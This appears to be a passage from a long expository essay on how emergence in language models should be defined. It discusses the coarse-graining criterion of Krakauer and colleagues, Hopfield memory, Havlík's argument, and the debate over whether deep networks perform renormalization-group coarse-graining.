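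The two wordings often lead to the same verdict, because four of the five conditions already mention a compressed description or representation. The fifth, generalization, concerns only what the system can do. The models that extended numerical records forward in time seem to meet that condition. They therefore pass on the loose reading but fail on the strict one, because Krakauer and colleagues point to no internal variable that produces the ability. If generalization alone were enough, researchers could again establish emergence from test results, a practice that Krakauer and colleagues criticise.

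Guth and Ménard's image networks also get different verdicts under the loose and strict standards. Their internal reorganisation satisfies the scaling condition and probably criticality, but a change in the statistics of the weights is not yet a set of variables from which one could predict the network's answers. Krakauer and colleagues still call the result an emergent capability. They are more cautious about OthelloGPT, a transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and formed an internal representation of the board. They describe this representation as compressed and causally relevant, but do not call the capability truly emergent, because they think there is only weak evidence that the representation causes the network's predictions. So they seem to apply the loose standard to the image networks and the strict one to OthelloGPT.

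The more plausible reading is that the coarse-grained variables are required and the five conditions are forms the evidence can take. The introduction supports this, since it says evidence for emergence could include novel bases, broken scaling and gains in generalization. Requiring coarse-grained variables also gives the criterion most of its force. Another way to reconcile the wordings is to take "at least some" as describing how scientists use the word "emergence" in general, and "at minimum" as the rule for language models. This doesn't quite fit, because "one or more" appears in the conclusions about language models.

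Later writers have interpreted the criterion in different ways. Berti and colleagues quote the "at minimum" sentence as the definition and conclude that an ability is most convincingly emergent when a compressed internal mechanism explains it. The essay *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) describes emergent capabilities as competencies that may appear suddenly with scale or through internal reorganisation, which implies that a jump in scale could be enough for emergence.

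Krakauer and colleagues posted the preprint in June 2025. A copy dated September 2025 contains both wordings and an acknowledgment of referees' comments, so the ambiguity seems to have remained after at least one round of review. *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A* published the paper in 2026, and the wording in that version may differ.

The strict rule, which requires coarse-grained variables that predict a system's behaviour and screen off the detail, is necessary but not sufficient for emergence. A pocket calculator satisfies it, because the stored digits explain the calculator's answers without any mention of transistors. Krakauer and colleagues note that engineered systems generally have such variables, but that people rarely call these systems emergent because engineers designed them that way. A language model's variables must therefore also be new, meaning that the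 network formed them and did not have them from the start.

### Five questions for a claimed case

Krakauer and colleagues do not turn their criterion into a procedure. Their wording nevertheless suggests five questions that one can ask about any claimed case:

1. Does the network contain an internal variable much smaller than its activations?
2. Does this variable predict the behaviour?
3. Does changing the variable change the behaviour?
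4. Once one knows the variable, does finer detail stop mattering?
5. Was the variable absent earlier in training or in smaller models?

A made-up example illustrates each question. Suppose a program writes strings of round brackets and chooses each bracket based only on the depth, the number of brackets still open. At depth zero, it always opens a new one. A researcher then trains a small transformer to predict the next bracket. After ten brackets, there are 252 possible strings but only six possible depths, because the depth must be an even number from 0 to 10. The depth also follows a rule of its own, rising by one with every opening bracket and falling by one with every closing bracket. The researcher wants to know whether the transformer tracks the depth.

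A researcher can look for an internal variable with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a quantity from the network's activations. If the network represents each bracket with 128 numbers, ten brackets take 1,280 numbers in each layer, while their nesting depth is a single number. But a powerful probe's success is weak evidence that the network computes the depth. The activations probably still contain the brackets themselves, so the probe could compute the depth by counting them.

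The variable has to predict the network's mistakes as well as its correct outputs. If the probe reads a depth of 1 when the true depth is 0, the network should wrongly predict that a closing bracket could come next. A variable that matches the network's output only when the network is right may be tracking the correct answer rather than the network's computation.

Good prediction could still be a coincidence, so the next step is an intervention: changing an internal quantity and checking whether the output changes as predicted. For example, changing the internal depth from 2 to 0 should make the network stop expecting a closing bracket. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports a similar experiment on attention patterns, which record how much weight a head gives to each earlier token. The researchers found that copying patterns from a trained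 model into a checkpoint saved earlier in training could bring out a capability the checkpoint had lacked. This is good evidence that the patterns help cause the capability, but weaker evidence that a short description of the patterns could replace the rest of the network.

The fourth question, about screening off, is meant to test this. The strings "((" and "()((" both have a depth of 2, so the transformer should give a closing bracket the same probability after each. If it gives 0.5 after one and 0.3 after the other, something besides depth affects its prediction. Adding square brackets would make depth insufficient even for a perfect network. The depth is 1 after both "(" and "[", but the correct closing bracket differs, so the network has to remember which kinds are open and in what order.

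A coarse description of a real model can at best come close to perfect screening off, because the weights and the input always determine the network's probabilities exactly. One therefore has to choose how much loss of accuracy to tolerate, as Liu and Zhang do in their general definition. Krakauer and colleagues specify neither a tolerance nor how much smaller than the activations a variable must be. They also have reason to expect difficulty in finding a small, accurate description. They quote researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, who found massive complexity behind a model's responses even in fairly simple contexts. Those researchers concluded that only an extremely large causal graph could describe the mechanisms faithfully.

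Asking whether a variable was absent earlier excludes variables that come with the design. Many transformers, for example, receive the position of each token as part of their input, so even an untrained network has that information. The variable does not have to appear suddenly, so a depth variable that formed gradually over a million training steps would pass. But comparing one small model with one large model is a poor test, because the small model may lack a variable only because of its random starting weights. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* reports experiments in which capabilities appeared at different points in training depending on those weights, and larger models acquired them more often and earlier.

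Berti and colleagues use a shorter test with three questions: whether a small circuit tracks the ability, whether intervening on the circuit changes the behaviour, and whether knowing the circuit's state makes the details of the weights unnecessary for predicting the behaviour. They report that interpretability research, which studies what happens inside networks, has begun to answer these questions for a handful of abilities. Most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued remain untested.

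### Whether the criterion changes the subject

One objection is that Wei and colleagues' definition addresses a different question, whether developers can forecast a larger model's abilities from those of smaller ones. That question matters in practice. In Quanta Magazine's *The Unpredictable Abilities Emerging From Large AI Models* (2023), Deep Ganguli of Anthropic said that researchers could not tell in which applications a capability for harm would arise smoothly and in which it would arise unpredictably. *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* raises the same problem for policy.

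The critics of Wei and colleagues care about foresight too. Miller, in *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, quotes Schaeffer as saying of artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that matches people across most kinds of work, that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming." For foresight, it hardly matters whether an ability rests on a compact internal variable. A model that suddenly became able to write working malware by recombining memorised code could fail the coarse-graining criterion and still be dangerous.

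Wei and colleagues also have a claim to the word "emergence". Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, which presents their definition to a wider public, traces the idea that quantitative change can produce new behaviour to Anderson's essay. Krakauer and colleagues also cite the essay, but they complain that language-model researchers have almost entirely lost its argument about effective theories.

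Krakauer and colleagues argue that emergence matters because it makes systems much easier to describe, predict and control. Engineers can build a bridge without quantum mechanics, and economists can forecast recessions, if imperfectly, from unemployment and interest rates without following every individual. Coarse variables, unlike benchmark curves, also give people something they can change to control a system. In the bracket example, someone who had found the depth variable could predict the network's output without examining its weights, and could alter its behaviour by changing one number.

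This is a good reason to look for coarse variables in existing models, but it doesn't address the worry about models not yet built. The equations of fluid dynamics describe how water flows, but they don't predict that it freezes at 0°C. Likewise, an effective theory of one network may not predict which variables a larger network will form. Krakauer and colleagues concede that they have no theory of which tasks a model can master just by getting larger and which require a change in its internal structure.

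Measurements inside the network may eventually help with forecasting as well. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) fitted an equation to five models from Pythia, a family of publicly available language models. With the equation's constants fixed, it then predicted when an attention head that attends to the previous token would form in six other models. All six predictions fell within the 25% margin set in advance, with a median error of 5%. Five of the six models were versions of Pythia trained on text without duplicates, so they were similar to the models used for fitting. OLMo-1B provided a stronger check because it has a different architecture and different training data. Its measured value for the main constant was 1.244, compared with the 1.241 fitted to Pythia.

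This is a single preprint about a simple component that researchers already knew how to recognise, and predicting when such a head forms is very different from predicting when a model will be able to write malware. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* reports a dependence on random starting weights, which may also limit such forecasts. For some abilities, it might only be possible to predict the odds that a training run will have produced them by a given point.

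## Emergence in trained systems and in physical matter

Krakauer and colleagues ask for evidence from inside the network because they think emergence is harder to establish in systems that learn than in ordinary matter. Their example of ordinary matter is quartz, which is piezoelectric, so squeezing a crystal produces a voltage. The effect appears when enough silicon and oxygen atoms bond under high pressure, and no single atom has it. Nobody designed the atoms to produce a voltage, and no process of learning or selection favoured that effect.

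They call it knowledge-out emergence when many simple, nearly identical components follow simple rules and produce complex behaviour. Knowledge-in emergence happens in systems that adapt or learn, such as organisms, brains, economies and language models. These systems take facts and rules from an already complex environment. A physicist who knows how atoms bond can see that nothing in the rules refers to a voltage, so the voltage must come from the atoms acting together. That reasoning doesn't work for a language model's ability to add, because the training text contains sums.

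### Five examples of knowledge-in emergence

Krakauer and colleagues list five phenomena that scientists widely regard as knowledge-in emergence. For each, they pair what the parts do with what the whole does:

| Phenomenon | What the parts do | What the whole does |
|---|---|---|
| Insect trails | Each insect leaves a chemical trace that prompts others to act | The colony finds and gathers resources efficiently |
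| Turing patterns | Activating and inhibiting chemicals spread at different speeds | Stripes, segments and spirals form |
| Flocking | Each bird keeps its distance, matches its neighbours' direction and stays near them | The flock avoids obstacles together |
| Visual receptive fields | Cells maximise the information they share with one another | Cells respond to contrast between a spot and its surroundings |
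| Hopfield memory | Each unit switches on or off when its total input crosses a threshold | The network recovers stored patterns from damaged copies |

They add that the right-hand column alone would not justify a claim of emergence in any of these cases. One also has to know the local mechanism and how it produces the large-scale property.

Hopfield memory, which the physicist John Hopfield proposed in 1982, is the closest of the five to a language model, because training sets a separate connection strength for every pair of units. Each unit has the value +1 or −1, and a memory is a pattern $\xi$ of such values. In the simplest version, storing one pattern in $N$ units means setting the connection between units $i$ and $j$ to $J_{ij} = \xi_i \xi_j / N$. To recall the pattern, each unit in turn adds up all the units' current values $s_j$, weighted by the connections, and takes the sign of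 the total:

$$s_i \leftarrow \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_j J_{ij}s_j\Big) = \operatorname{sign}(\xi_i m), \qquad m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \xi_j s_j.$$

The overlap $m$ measures how closely the network's current state resembles the stored pattern. If 20 of 100 units have the wrong value, $m$ is (80 − 20)/100 = 0.6. Because $m$ is positive, every unit takes its stored value when it is updated, no matter which 20 were wrong. The network has almost 5,000 pairs of units, but $m$ alone is enough to predict whether it will recover the memory.

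A network that stores several patterns has one overlap for each. According to McKenzie's review *Emergence*, recall works until the number of patterns reaches about 14% of the number of units, after which the network starts to produce spurious memories. McKenzie also points out that nobody explicitly programs the error correction. Training stores the patterns, and the units repair them by acting together. Hopfield memory therefore shows that a system can have an effective variable even though training sets each connection individually.

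### Generic and genetic mechanisms

Krakauer and colleagues compare their distinction to the biologist Stuart Newman's between "generic" and "genetic" mechanisms. Generic mechanisms are physical processes that living tissue shares with non-living matter. Newman and Comper's examples include gravity, viscous flow, adhesion and waves of chemical concentration. Genetic mechanisms depend on what evolution has built into an organism.

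Many biological structures depend on both. Newman (2019), in *Inherency of Form and Function in Animal Development and Evolution*, gives the example of cadherins, proteins that hold animal cells together while letting them slide past one another. A cluster of such cells therefore behaves as a liquid and tends to become a sphere, as a water droplet does. If two kinds of cells differ in how strongly they stick to their own kind, they separate as oil and water do. In some animals, this separation directly explains how the early embryo forms its layers. Newman argues that such features appeared independently of natural selection, even though cadherins are products of evolution.

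The distinction is also unclear for Turing patterns. *Self-Organization and Genomic Causality in Models of Morphogenesis* notes that patterns also organise themselves in non-living chemical mixtures, such as the Belousov–Zhabotinsky reaction. The same kind of process can therefore be knowledge-out in a dish and knowledge-in in an embryo, depending on where the chemicals came from.

Trained networks may also have generic features. In Rajpal and Goodman's experiment, one of the two kinds of compression increased even in networks trained on scrambled targets.

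### What training could have put in

In knowledge-in systems, adaptation changes every component individually, so Krakauer and colleagues see no obvious source of structure that comes "for free". They also point out that neural networks are universal function approximators, so a large enough network can approximate almost any rule for turning inputs into outputs. Addition is such a rule, so training may have implicitly programmed a model to add, in which case they would hardly call that ability emergent.

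Test scores can't show whether a large model has learned a general rule for addition or stored the answers one by one, and it has plenty of room to store them. There are 810,000 addition problems with two three-digit numbers, and the largest GPT-3 model has more than 200,000 weights for each one.

How much training could have put into a model depends on what text contains. Each of the three possible roles of language would make the model's abilities less surprising in a different way. For example, a model might correctly predict that a wine glass will break if it falls on a stone floor.

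If language is a record of the world, the model has in effect read about glasses and floors. If language mirrors a "language of thought", the internal code some philosophers believe people reason in, the training text shows how people reason from "fragile" and "hard floor" to "broken". If language is a programming language, training may have produced a procedure for working out what happens to falling objects. Krakauer and colleagues suggest that next-token training combined with instruction tuning, which trains the model on instructions paired with good responses, could in principle implement any computable function.

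This argument works well against claims of emergence that rest on surprise, but less well against claims that meet the coarse-graining criterion. Text contains many coarse-grainings that people have already made, such as temperature, price and checkmate. A network trained on physics textbooks might learn to track temperature with a small internal variable that predicts and controls its answers and did not exist before training. Krakauer and colleagues do not say whether such a variable counts as new if people had already invented the quantity it tracks. The argument from programming also has a gap, because training may not find the weights that carry out a procedure even if such weights exist.

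Krakauer and colleagues describe a limiting case in which a model needs no coarse-graining because it has an internal counterpart for everything in its environment that can vary independently. A network that stored all 810,000 sums separately would come close to this limit for three-digit addition.

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ sequences of ten tokens, too many for any network to handle each one separately. Any model therefore has to treat many different prompts alike, but it doesn't necessarily do so with a few compact variables. It could instead rely on millions of narrow rules, each covering a small share of prompts. Such a model would generalise to some new prompts and still have no effective theory that anyone could write down.

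### Unplanned variables, evolved organs and factory quartz

Training rewards a language model only for predicting the next token. It does not specify any internal variables, so any that form may be as unplanned as the voltage in quartz. For example, OthelloGPT represents the board internally, although its training data contained only moves. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, by the philosopher Vladimír Havlík, gives the example of BERT, a Google model trained to fill in hidden words, which learned much of the grammatical structure of sentences without any grammar labels.

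The comparison with quartz is imperfect, because knowing a sentence's grammar helps a model predict its words. Training therefore indirectly favours an internal variable that tracks grammar, whereas the voltage doesn't help a quartz crystal form. A heart is a better comparison, because natural selection favoured hearts indirectly, for helping animals survive and reproduce. Krakauer and colleagues count bodily organs as products of knowledge-in emergence, so they can't consistently reject an internal variable on the grounds that training favoured it indirectly.

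Their own example of insect trails suggests that even direct selection does not rule out emergence. Insect colonies that gather food efficiently are likely to produce more offspring, so selection probably favours the emergent property listed in the right-hand column of the table.

Deliberately designed systems can also have emergent properties, although people rarely call engineered systems emergent. Manufacturers grow quartz crystals for watches because quartz is piezoelectric, and a factory-grown crystal produces its voltage in the same way as a natural one. McKenzie defines emergence as novelty, and this definition does not depend on a property's origin. McKenzie also discusses "materials by design", the hope that engineers will one day specify the properties they want and have a computer find a suitable material. A superconductor found this way would be as emergent as one found by accident.

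It is more useful to ask how much of a system its designer specified than whether it was trained. Someone who grows quartz sets the temperature and pressure, and the atoms arrange themselves. Someone who designs a calculator chip lays out its circuits. The developers of a language model choose the architecture, the text and the training objective, and the training procedure then sets billions of weights. If the text effectively determined those weights one pattern at a time, the model resembles the chip. If the weights settled into an organisation that nobody specified and that a few variables describe, the model is more like the crystal. Training is compatible with both, so it is a reason to look inside the network but not to expect that emergence will be absent.

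### Havlík's argument from nonlinear dynamics

Havlík thinks that the abilities of deep networks are emergent whether or not they appear suddenly. He objects to defining emergent abilities by scale because, if researchers had built only very large models, the abilities would have been the same even with no small models for comparison.

His positive argument begins with the artificial neuron, which adds up its weighted inputs and applies a simple function to the total. The ability to recognise a cat belongs to the whole network, not to any single neuron or layer, and it depends on the network being nonlinear. If two successive layers only multiplied their inputs by the weight matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$, the result would be $W_2(W_1x) = (W_2W_1)x$, which one layer could calculate. A nonlinear step between the layers, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, prevents them from collapsing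 into one and allows the network to learn complex patterns.

Nonlinearity also makes training sensitive to its starting point. Havlík cites a 2021 study by Summers and Dinneen, who found that changing a single initial weight by about $10^{-10}$ could affect the result as much as choosing new values for all of them. Havlík concludes that nobody can work out a network's abilities by analysing its neurons, and that the only way to find out what it will learn is to train it. He compares this to cellular automata, which have to be run to find their state after many steps. The philosopher Mark Bedau calls such systems weakly emergent.

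Havlík applies the same reasoning to Lu and colleagues' claim that the supposedly emergent abilities are mostly in-context learning. He argues that, at the level of neurons, solved examples and the question that follows them are both just patterns of input. The input is part of the network's computation, so one cannot credit an ability to the examples and deny it to the model.

Havlík explains well why inspecting neurons one at a time reveals so little. But his argument, like McKenzie's definition, also applies to a network that has memorised its answers, since memorisation depends on many neurons acting together. Krakauer and colleagues would still ask which internal variables produce the ability and whether the finer detail stops mattering once we know them.

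Cellular automata also fit the criterion better than Havlík's comparison suggests. Israeli and Goldenfeld found exact coarse descriptions even for some rules whose individual cells look random. So a system can have a short description of its large-scale behaviour even if following its details requires simulating it.

Havlík doubts that a mechanistic explanation of a network would be satisfactory, because nobody could deduce the network's general abilities from a description of each neuron. The coarse-graining criterion does not require that deduction. As Havlík notes, physicists had laws relating pressure, temperature and volume before they could explain those laws in terms of molecules. Researchers could likewise propose an internal variable and test it by intervention, without first deriving it from the weights.

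Some of the researchers he quotes have compared the scaling laws for language models to the ideal gas law, because both relate large-scale quantities while ignoring most small-scale detail. The scaling laws do predict a model's average loss without reference to individual weights, but they use the model's size, the amount of text and the amount of computation, all of which the developers choose, rather than variables that the network formed during training.

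## The renormalization group and whether deep networks coarse-grain their inputs

Physicists use the renormalization group to derive an effective theory from a detailed one. They coarse-grain a system, work out the rules that the coarser variables follow, and then repeat the process on those variables, tracking how the rules change. A deep network also transforms its input repeatedly, layer by layer, and in 2014 two physicists claimed that for one kind of network the two procedures are mathematically the same. If this were true of deep networks in general, their layers would automatically produce effective variables, and depth alone would be enough to meet much of the coarse-graining criterion.

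### Thinning out a chain of spins

The simplest case is the one-dimensional Ising chain, a model of a magnet that one can solve by hand. It is a long row of spins $s_i$, each +1 or −1, and only neighbours affect each other. The probability of any pattern of spins is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(K\sum_i s_i s_{i+1}\Big),$$

where $K$ is the strength of the interaction divided by the temperature. At $K = 1$, two neighbours are $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely to agree as to differ.

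One step of renormalization removes every second spin by summing the probabilities over both of its values, which leaves the correct probabilities for the remaining spins. In a row of three spins, the middle one, $s_2$, appears only in the factor $\exp(K s_2(s_1+s_3))$. Summing this factor over $s_2 = \pm 1$ gives $2\cosh 2K$ if the outer spins agree and 2 if they differ.

The result depends only on whether $s_1$ and $s_3$ agree, so it has the same form as a direct interaction between them with some new strength $K'$. Such an interaction makes agreement $e^{2K'}$ times as likely as disagreement, and therefore $e^{2K'} = \cosh 2K$. Since $\tanh K' = (e^{2K'}-1)/(e^{2K'}+1)$, this becomes

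$$\tanh K' = \frac{\cosh 2K - 1}{\cosh 2K + 1} = \tanh^2 K.$$

The square makes intuitive sense because neighbours in the thinned chain were two places apart in the original. In a long chain, the correlation between neighbouring spins is $\tanh K$, and the correlation between spins two places apart is $\tanh^2 K$.

The thinned chain is again an Ising chain, so one can repeat the step as often as one likes. Starting from $K = 1$:

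| Steps | Distance between remaining spins | $K$ | Chance that neighbours agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 88% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.66 | 79% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.35 | 67% |
| 3 | 8 | 0.11 | 56% |
| 4 | 16 | 0.01 | 51% |

This movement of $K$ is called the flow. A fixed point is a value that the step leaves unchanged, which requires $\tanh K = \tanh^2 K$, so $\tanh K$ must be 0 or 1. At $K = 0$ the spins are independent, and at infinite $K$, or zero temperature, they are all aligned. Every chain above zero temperature flows to $K = 0$, however strongly its neighbouring spins interact. At a large enough scale it behaves like a row of independent spins, so it never magnetises by itself.

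Near a fixed point, physicists call a quantity relevant if it grows with each step, irrelevant if it shrinks and marginal if it stays the same. Suppose a chain is almost perfectly aligned, with $\tanh K = 1 - t$ for some tiny $t$. After one step $t$ becomes $2t - t^2$, which is roughly double, so a small departure from perfect alignment is relevant. Near the other fixed point, an interaction of 0.01 becomes about 0.0001 after one step, so weak interactions there are irrelevant. An irrelevant quantity drops out of the large-scale description, but it can still have large effects at short distances.

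The thinned chain is an exact effective theory of the spins that remain. One number, $K'$, gives the probability of every pattern they can form, without reference to the removed spins. Unlike the effective theories of fluids and cellular automata, it predicts how often each pattern occurs at a fixed temperature, not how one pattern turns into the next.

In two dimensions, physicists have to approximate, because removing spins from a square grid makes the remaining ones interact with more than their nearest neighbours, and further steps add new kinds of interaction. The two-dimensional model also has a critical temperature, 2.269 in units of the interaction strength, at which spins remain correlated over long distances. Slightly above this temperature, random fluctuations destroy these correlations, and slightly below it, most spins line up, so the distance from the critical temperature is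 relevant.

The physicist Kenneth Wilson realised that almost all the interactions in such theories are irrelevant (de Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and Cheng, 2019, *Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?*). A handful of parameters is then enough at large scales, and systems with different microscopic details can behave alike. Renormalization can thus compress parameters as well as states, although Rajpal and Goodman use it to illustrate only the compression of states. A similar explanation of deep learning would require most details of the data, and perhaps most of the weights, to be irrelevant in this sense.

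### Mehta and Schwab's mapping

*An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning* (Mehta and Schwab, 2014) uses restricted Boltzmann machines, an older kind of network that learns to imitate its training data. Each has a layer of visible units, which hold a data pattern such as the black and white pixels of an image, and a layer of hidden units. Every visible unit connects to every hidden unit, but units in the same layer don't connect to each other. The weights define an energy $E(v,h)$ for each combination of a visible pattern $v$ and a hidden pattern $h$, and the combination's probability is proportional to $e^{-E(v,h)}$.

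Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between the machine's distribution over visible patterns and the data's, and is zero when the two are identical. To make a deep network, one trains a machine, then uses its hidden patterns as training data for the next machine in the stack.

On the physics side, Mehta and Schwab used an approximate method that Leo Kadanoff invented for cases in which nobody can carry out renormalization exactly. It starts from spins $v$ with energy $H(v)$, adds a smaller number of new spins $h$, and links the two sets through a function $T(v,h)$. Each new spin might, for example, tend to follow the majority in a 2 × 2 block. Summing over the original spins leaves an energy for the new ones:

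$$e^{-H'(h)} = \sum_v e^{T(v,h) - H(v)}.$$

One then adjusts $T$ to make the free energies of the two systems as close as possible. The free energy is minus the logarithm of the sum of $e^{-H}$ over all patterns.

The mapping pairs the two procedures as follows:

| Kadanoff's renormalization | Stacked restricted Boltzmann machines |
|---|---|
| Original spins | Visible units |
| New, coarser spins | Hidden units |
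| Energy $H(v)$ | Minus the logarithm of the data's probabilities, up to a constant |
| Linking function $T(v,h)$ | $H(v) - E(v,h)$ |
| Next coarse-graining step | Next machine in the stack |
| Adjust $T$ to match free energies | Adjust weights to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence |

Substituting $T = H - E$ into Kadanoff's formula cancels $H(v)$ and leaves $\sum_v e^{-E(v,h)}$ on the right-hand side. Up to a constant factor, this is the machine's distribution over hidden patterns, so the coarser spins and the hidden units have the same energy.

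The algebra is correct, but it requires very few assumptions. Mehta and Schwab remark that it does not depend on the form of $E$. Because the fourth row of the table defines $T$ as whatever makes the two sides equal, the identity also holds for a machine with random weights, so it cannot explain what training does.

They call a renormalization step exact when $T$ satisfies a stronger requirement, the trace condition. For every visible pattern $v$,

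$$\sum_h e^{T(v,h)} = 1.$$

In that case $e^{T(v,h)}$ is the probability of the hidden pattern $h$ given $v$, and the condition requires these probabilities to add up to 1. Mehta and Schwab show that the machine then reproduces the data's distribution exactly. In practice training is approximate, and a machine with a limited number of hidden units cannot match every distribution. The two procedures then minimise different quantities (last row of the table), and Mehta and Schwab acknowledge that they are different approximations.

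In one of their two examples, the one-dimensional chain, they built a network by hand in which each layer has half as many spins as the one below and the interaction strengths follow the tanh rule. This network carries out renormalization exactly, but nobody trained it, and its hidden layers receive no information from half of the visible spins.

For the two-dimensional model, Mehta and Schwab trained a network with layers of 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 units on 40 × 40 grids of spins at a temperature slightly above the critical one. After training, each hidden unit depended mainly on a compact patch of spins, and the patches grew larger from layer to layer, much as Kadanoff's blocks do. The 25 units at the top were enough to reconstruct the rough appearance of a 1,600-spin grid. The patches surprised Mehta and Schwab because they had not built any notion of neighbourhood into the network. But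 they had added a penalty that pushed weights towards zero. Neighbouring spins are the most strongly correlated, so a unit with few connections probably does best by connecting to spins that lie together. The patches are consistent with renormalization, but the penalty and the data may be enough to explain them.

### The argument over what the mapping proves

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, argued that renormalization has little to do with this kind of learning. They pointed out that two systems can have the same free energy but very different probabilities, so a machine that matches the free energy of its data may still have learned the wrong distribution.

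A single spin, treated as a coin, is enough to illustrate their counterexample. Suppose the data come from a fair coin, with $H = 0$ for both heads and tails, so that the sum of $e^{-H}$ is 2. The machine adds a hidden coin and gives each combination of the two coins a weight of 3/4 if the visible coin is heads and 1/4 if it is tails. The hidden coin has two sides, so the total is 2 × 3/4 + 2 × 1/4 = 2. The free energy is therefore exactly right, but the machine gives heads a probability of 75%.

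Schwab and Mehta (2016), in *Comment on "Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?"*, agreed that equal free energies are not enough and added that Kadanoff and his collaborators had known this in 1976. They replied that their own mapping requires the trace condition, which the counterexample violates. In the coin version, the sum over the hidden coin should be 1 for both heads and tails, but it is 1.5 for heads and 0.5 for tails. Schwab and Mehta thought a typographical error in their 2014 paper might have contributed to the misunderstanding by implying that the two requirements were equivalent.

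Lin and colleagues answered in a later version that the trace condition is also too weak, because it holds trivially for two systems that do not interact. In the coin example, suppose the hidden coin is a second fair coin with no connection to the first. Each of its sides has probability 1/2 whatever the visible coin shows, so the sum is 1 and the condition holds. The machine also reproduces the data perfectly. But the hidden coin is useless as a coarse-grained variable because it carries no information about the visible one.

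This is a strong reason not to treat the mapping as proof that the layers coarse-grain. De Mello Koch and colleagues find the proposed connection attractive but came to a similar view. They constructed examples that satisfy the 2014 equations but neither perform renormalization nor come from a Boltzmann machine.

Lin and colleagues also use a stricter definition of renormalization, in which the coarse system's energy must have the same form as the original's, with only the parameters changed. The thinned chain meets this requirement, which is why $K$ has a flow, but stacked machines need not meet it. Lin and colleagues do allow that one unsupervised method, MERA, produces a renormalization flow. MERA is a technique for approximating quantum states, and it works because its network has a special structure that a generic network lacks.

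The strong version of the claim still appeared in a 2020 review, *Machine Learning for Condensed Matter Physics*, which describes Mehta and Schwab's result as a very rigorous framework that could explain how deep networks learn.

### A numerical test on the Ising model

De Mello Koch and colleagues also checked the resemblance numerically. They trained a machine with 100 visible and 81 hidden units on patterns from a 10 × 10 Ising model, using 20,000 patterns at each of 60 temperatures. They gave the machine a pattern, computed the hidden units from it, used those to recompute the visible units, and repeated the cycle many times. Earlier studies had reported that patterns produced this way approach the critical temperature from any starting point, and argued that the process is closely related to renormalization.

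At the critical temperature, theory predicts that the correlation between two spins falls to 84% of its previous value each time the distance between them doubles. A related correlation, which uses the product of each spin with the sum of its four neighbours, falls to 25%, so it mainly tests structure at short distances. The machine's patterns matched the first prediction but not the second, so they resembled a critical magnet at large scales but not at small ones.

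The process also differed from renormalization in more basic ways. It kept all 100 spins instead of reducing their number, and it moved patterns towards the critical temperature. Renormalization moves them away, because the distance from that temperature is a relevant parameter, meaning one that grows with each step.

The results were more favourable for Mehta and Schwab's proposal that each layer performs one step of renormalization. De Mello Koch and colleagues compared a single layer with a single step and found similar patterns in the correlations between hidden and visible units. They found a further difference in how the temperature changed from step to step. These were small machines trained on spins, so the similarity is at most suggestive for other networks and data.

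### Relevant to what?

Lin and colleagues' deepest objection is that nothing in raw data marks some features as "relevant" and the rest as noise. A physicist who renormalizes a magnet has already decided to keep large-scale quantities such as the magnetisation, but a machine that learns to imitate raw data is not told what to keep.

Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2018), in *Mutual information, neural networks and the renormalization group*, explicitly trained a network to summarise a small block of spins while keeping as much information as possible about spins far away from the block. They argued that a machine trained only to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence does not perform renormalization.

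The two aims can conflict. Suppose a block contains two spins that flip at random but always agree, independently of everything else. A third spin in the block agrees 90% of the time with one far away. A machine that imitates all four spins with a single hidden unit does better by using the unit for the pair, because the paired spins share 1 bit of information, as much as a fair coin toss contains, while the third spin shares only 0.53 bits with the distant one. Koch-Janusz and Ringel's method would ignore the pair and keep the third spin.

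Their method, applied repeatedly to the two-dimensional Ising model, gave an estimate of 1.0 ± 0.15 for a quantity whose exact value is 1. The exact value means that the distance from the critical temperature doubles whenever the spacing between spins doubles, while their estimate corresponds to a factor between about 1.8 and 2.2. *Optimal Real-Space Renormalization-Group Transformations with Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports this estimate and notes that they did not obtain it with the standard numerical technique. The estimate is rough, but it agrees with theory on how fast a relevant quantity grows, which is the defining feature of a renormalization flow.

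Labels can also settle what is relevant. If a network learns to tell cats from dogs, the posture of the animal and the background are noise. Lin and colleagues express this with a notion from statistics. A summary $S(x)$ of the data $x$ is a sufficient statistic for a label $y$ if

$$P(y \mid x) = P(y \mid S(x)).$$

This is screening off under another name. In the bracket example from earlier, the depth is a sufficient statistic for the next bracket.

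Lin and colleagues also explain why depth might help a network find such summaries. They assume that the data arose through a series of steps, and prove that one can undo these steps one at a time without losing any information the data still contain about their origin. Their example is the Planck satellite, which measured radiation from the early universe. Astronomers reduced about a trillion recorded numbers to sky maps with about a billion, then to a map of the radiation with 100 million, then to 10,000 numbers describing how matter varied in density, and finally to about ten cosmological parameters. Each stage coarse-grains the data while keeping what bears on the parameters. But each stage is a different calculation, whereas renormalizing the Ising chain repeats the same step, and Lin and colleagues treat renormalization as only a special case of this kind of reduction.

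### From spins to text

Language models fit this account better than Boltzmann machines do. The next token serves as a label for the text before it, so training defines which information is relevant. In principle, a network could reduce a long passage to a sufficient statistic for what comes next. But training rewards the network for keeping what it needs and not for discarding the rest, whereas renormalization discards detail at every step by construction.

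The layout of text also makes renormalization harder to apply. Renormalization groups spins that lie close together on a grid, which works because interactions are mostly local. In text, letters form words, and words form sentences and paragraphs. McKenzie's *Emergence*, following the philosopher Michael Polanyi, uses these levels as an example of emergence. Each level has its own rules, such as grammar, and a literary genre does not depend on the alphabet or spelling of the language. But words, sentences and paragraphs vary in length, and the text does not mark all their boundaries. McKenzie also admits that the analogy with physics is imperfect, because in language an outside agent, the writer, creates the new entities within the rules.

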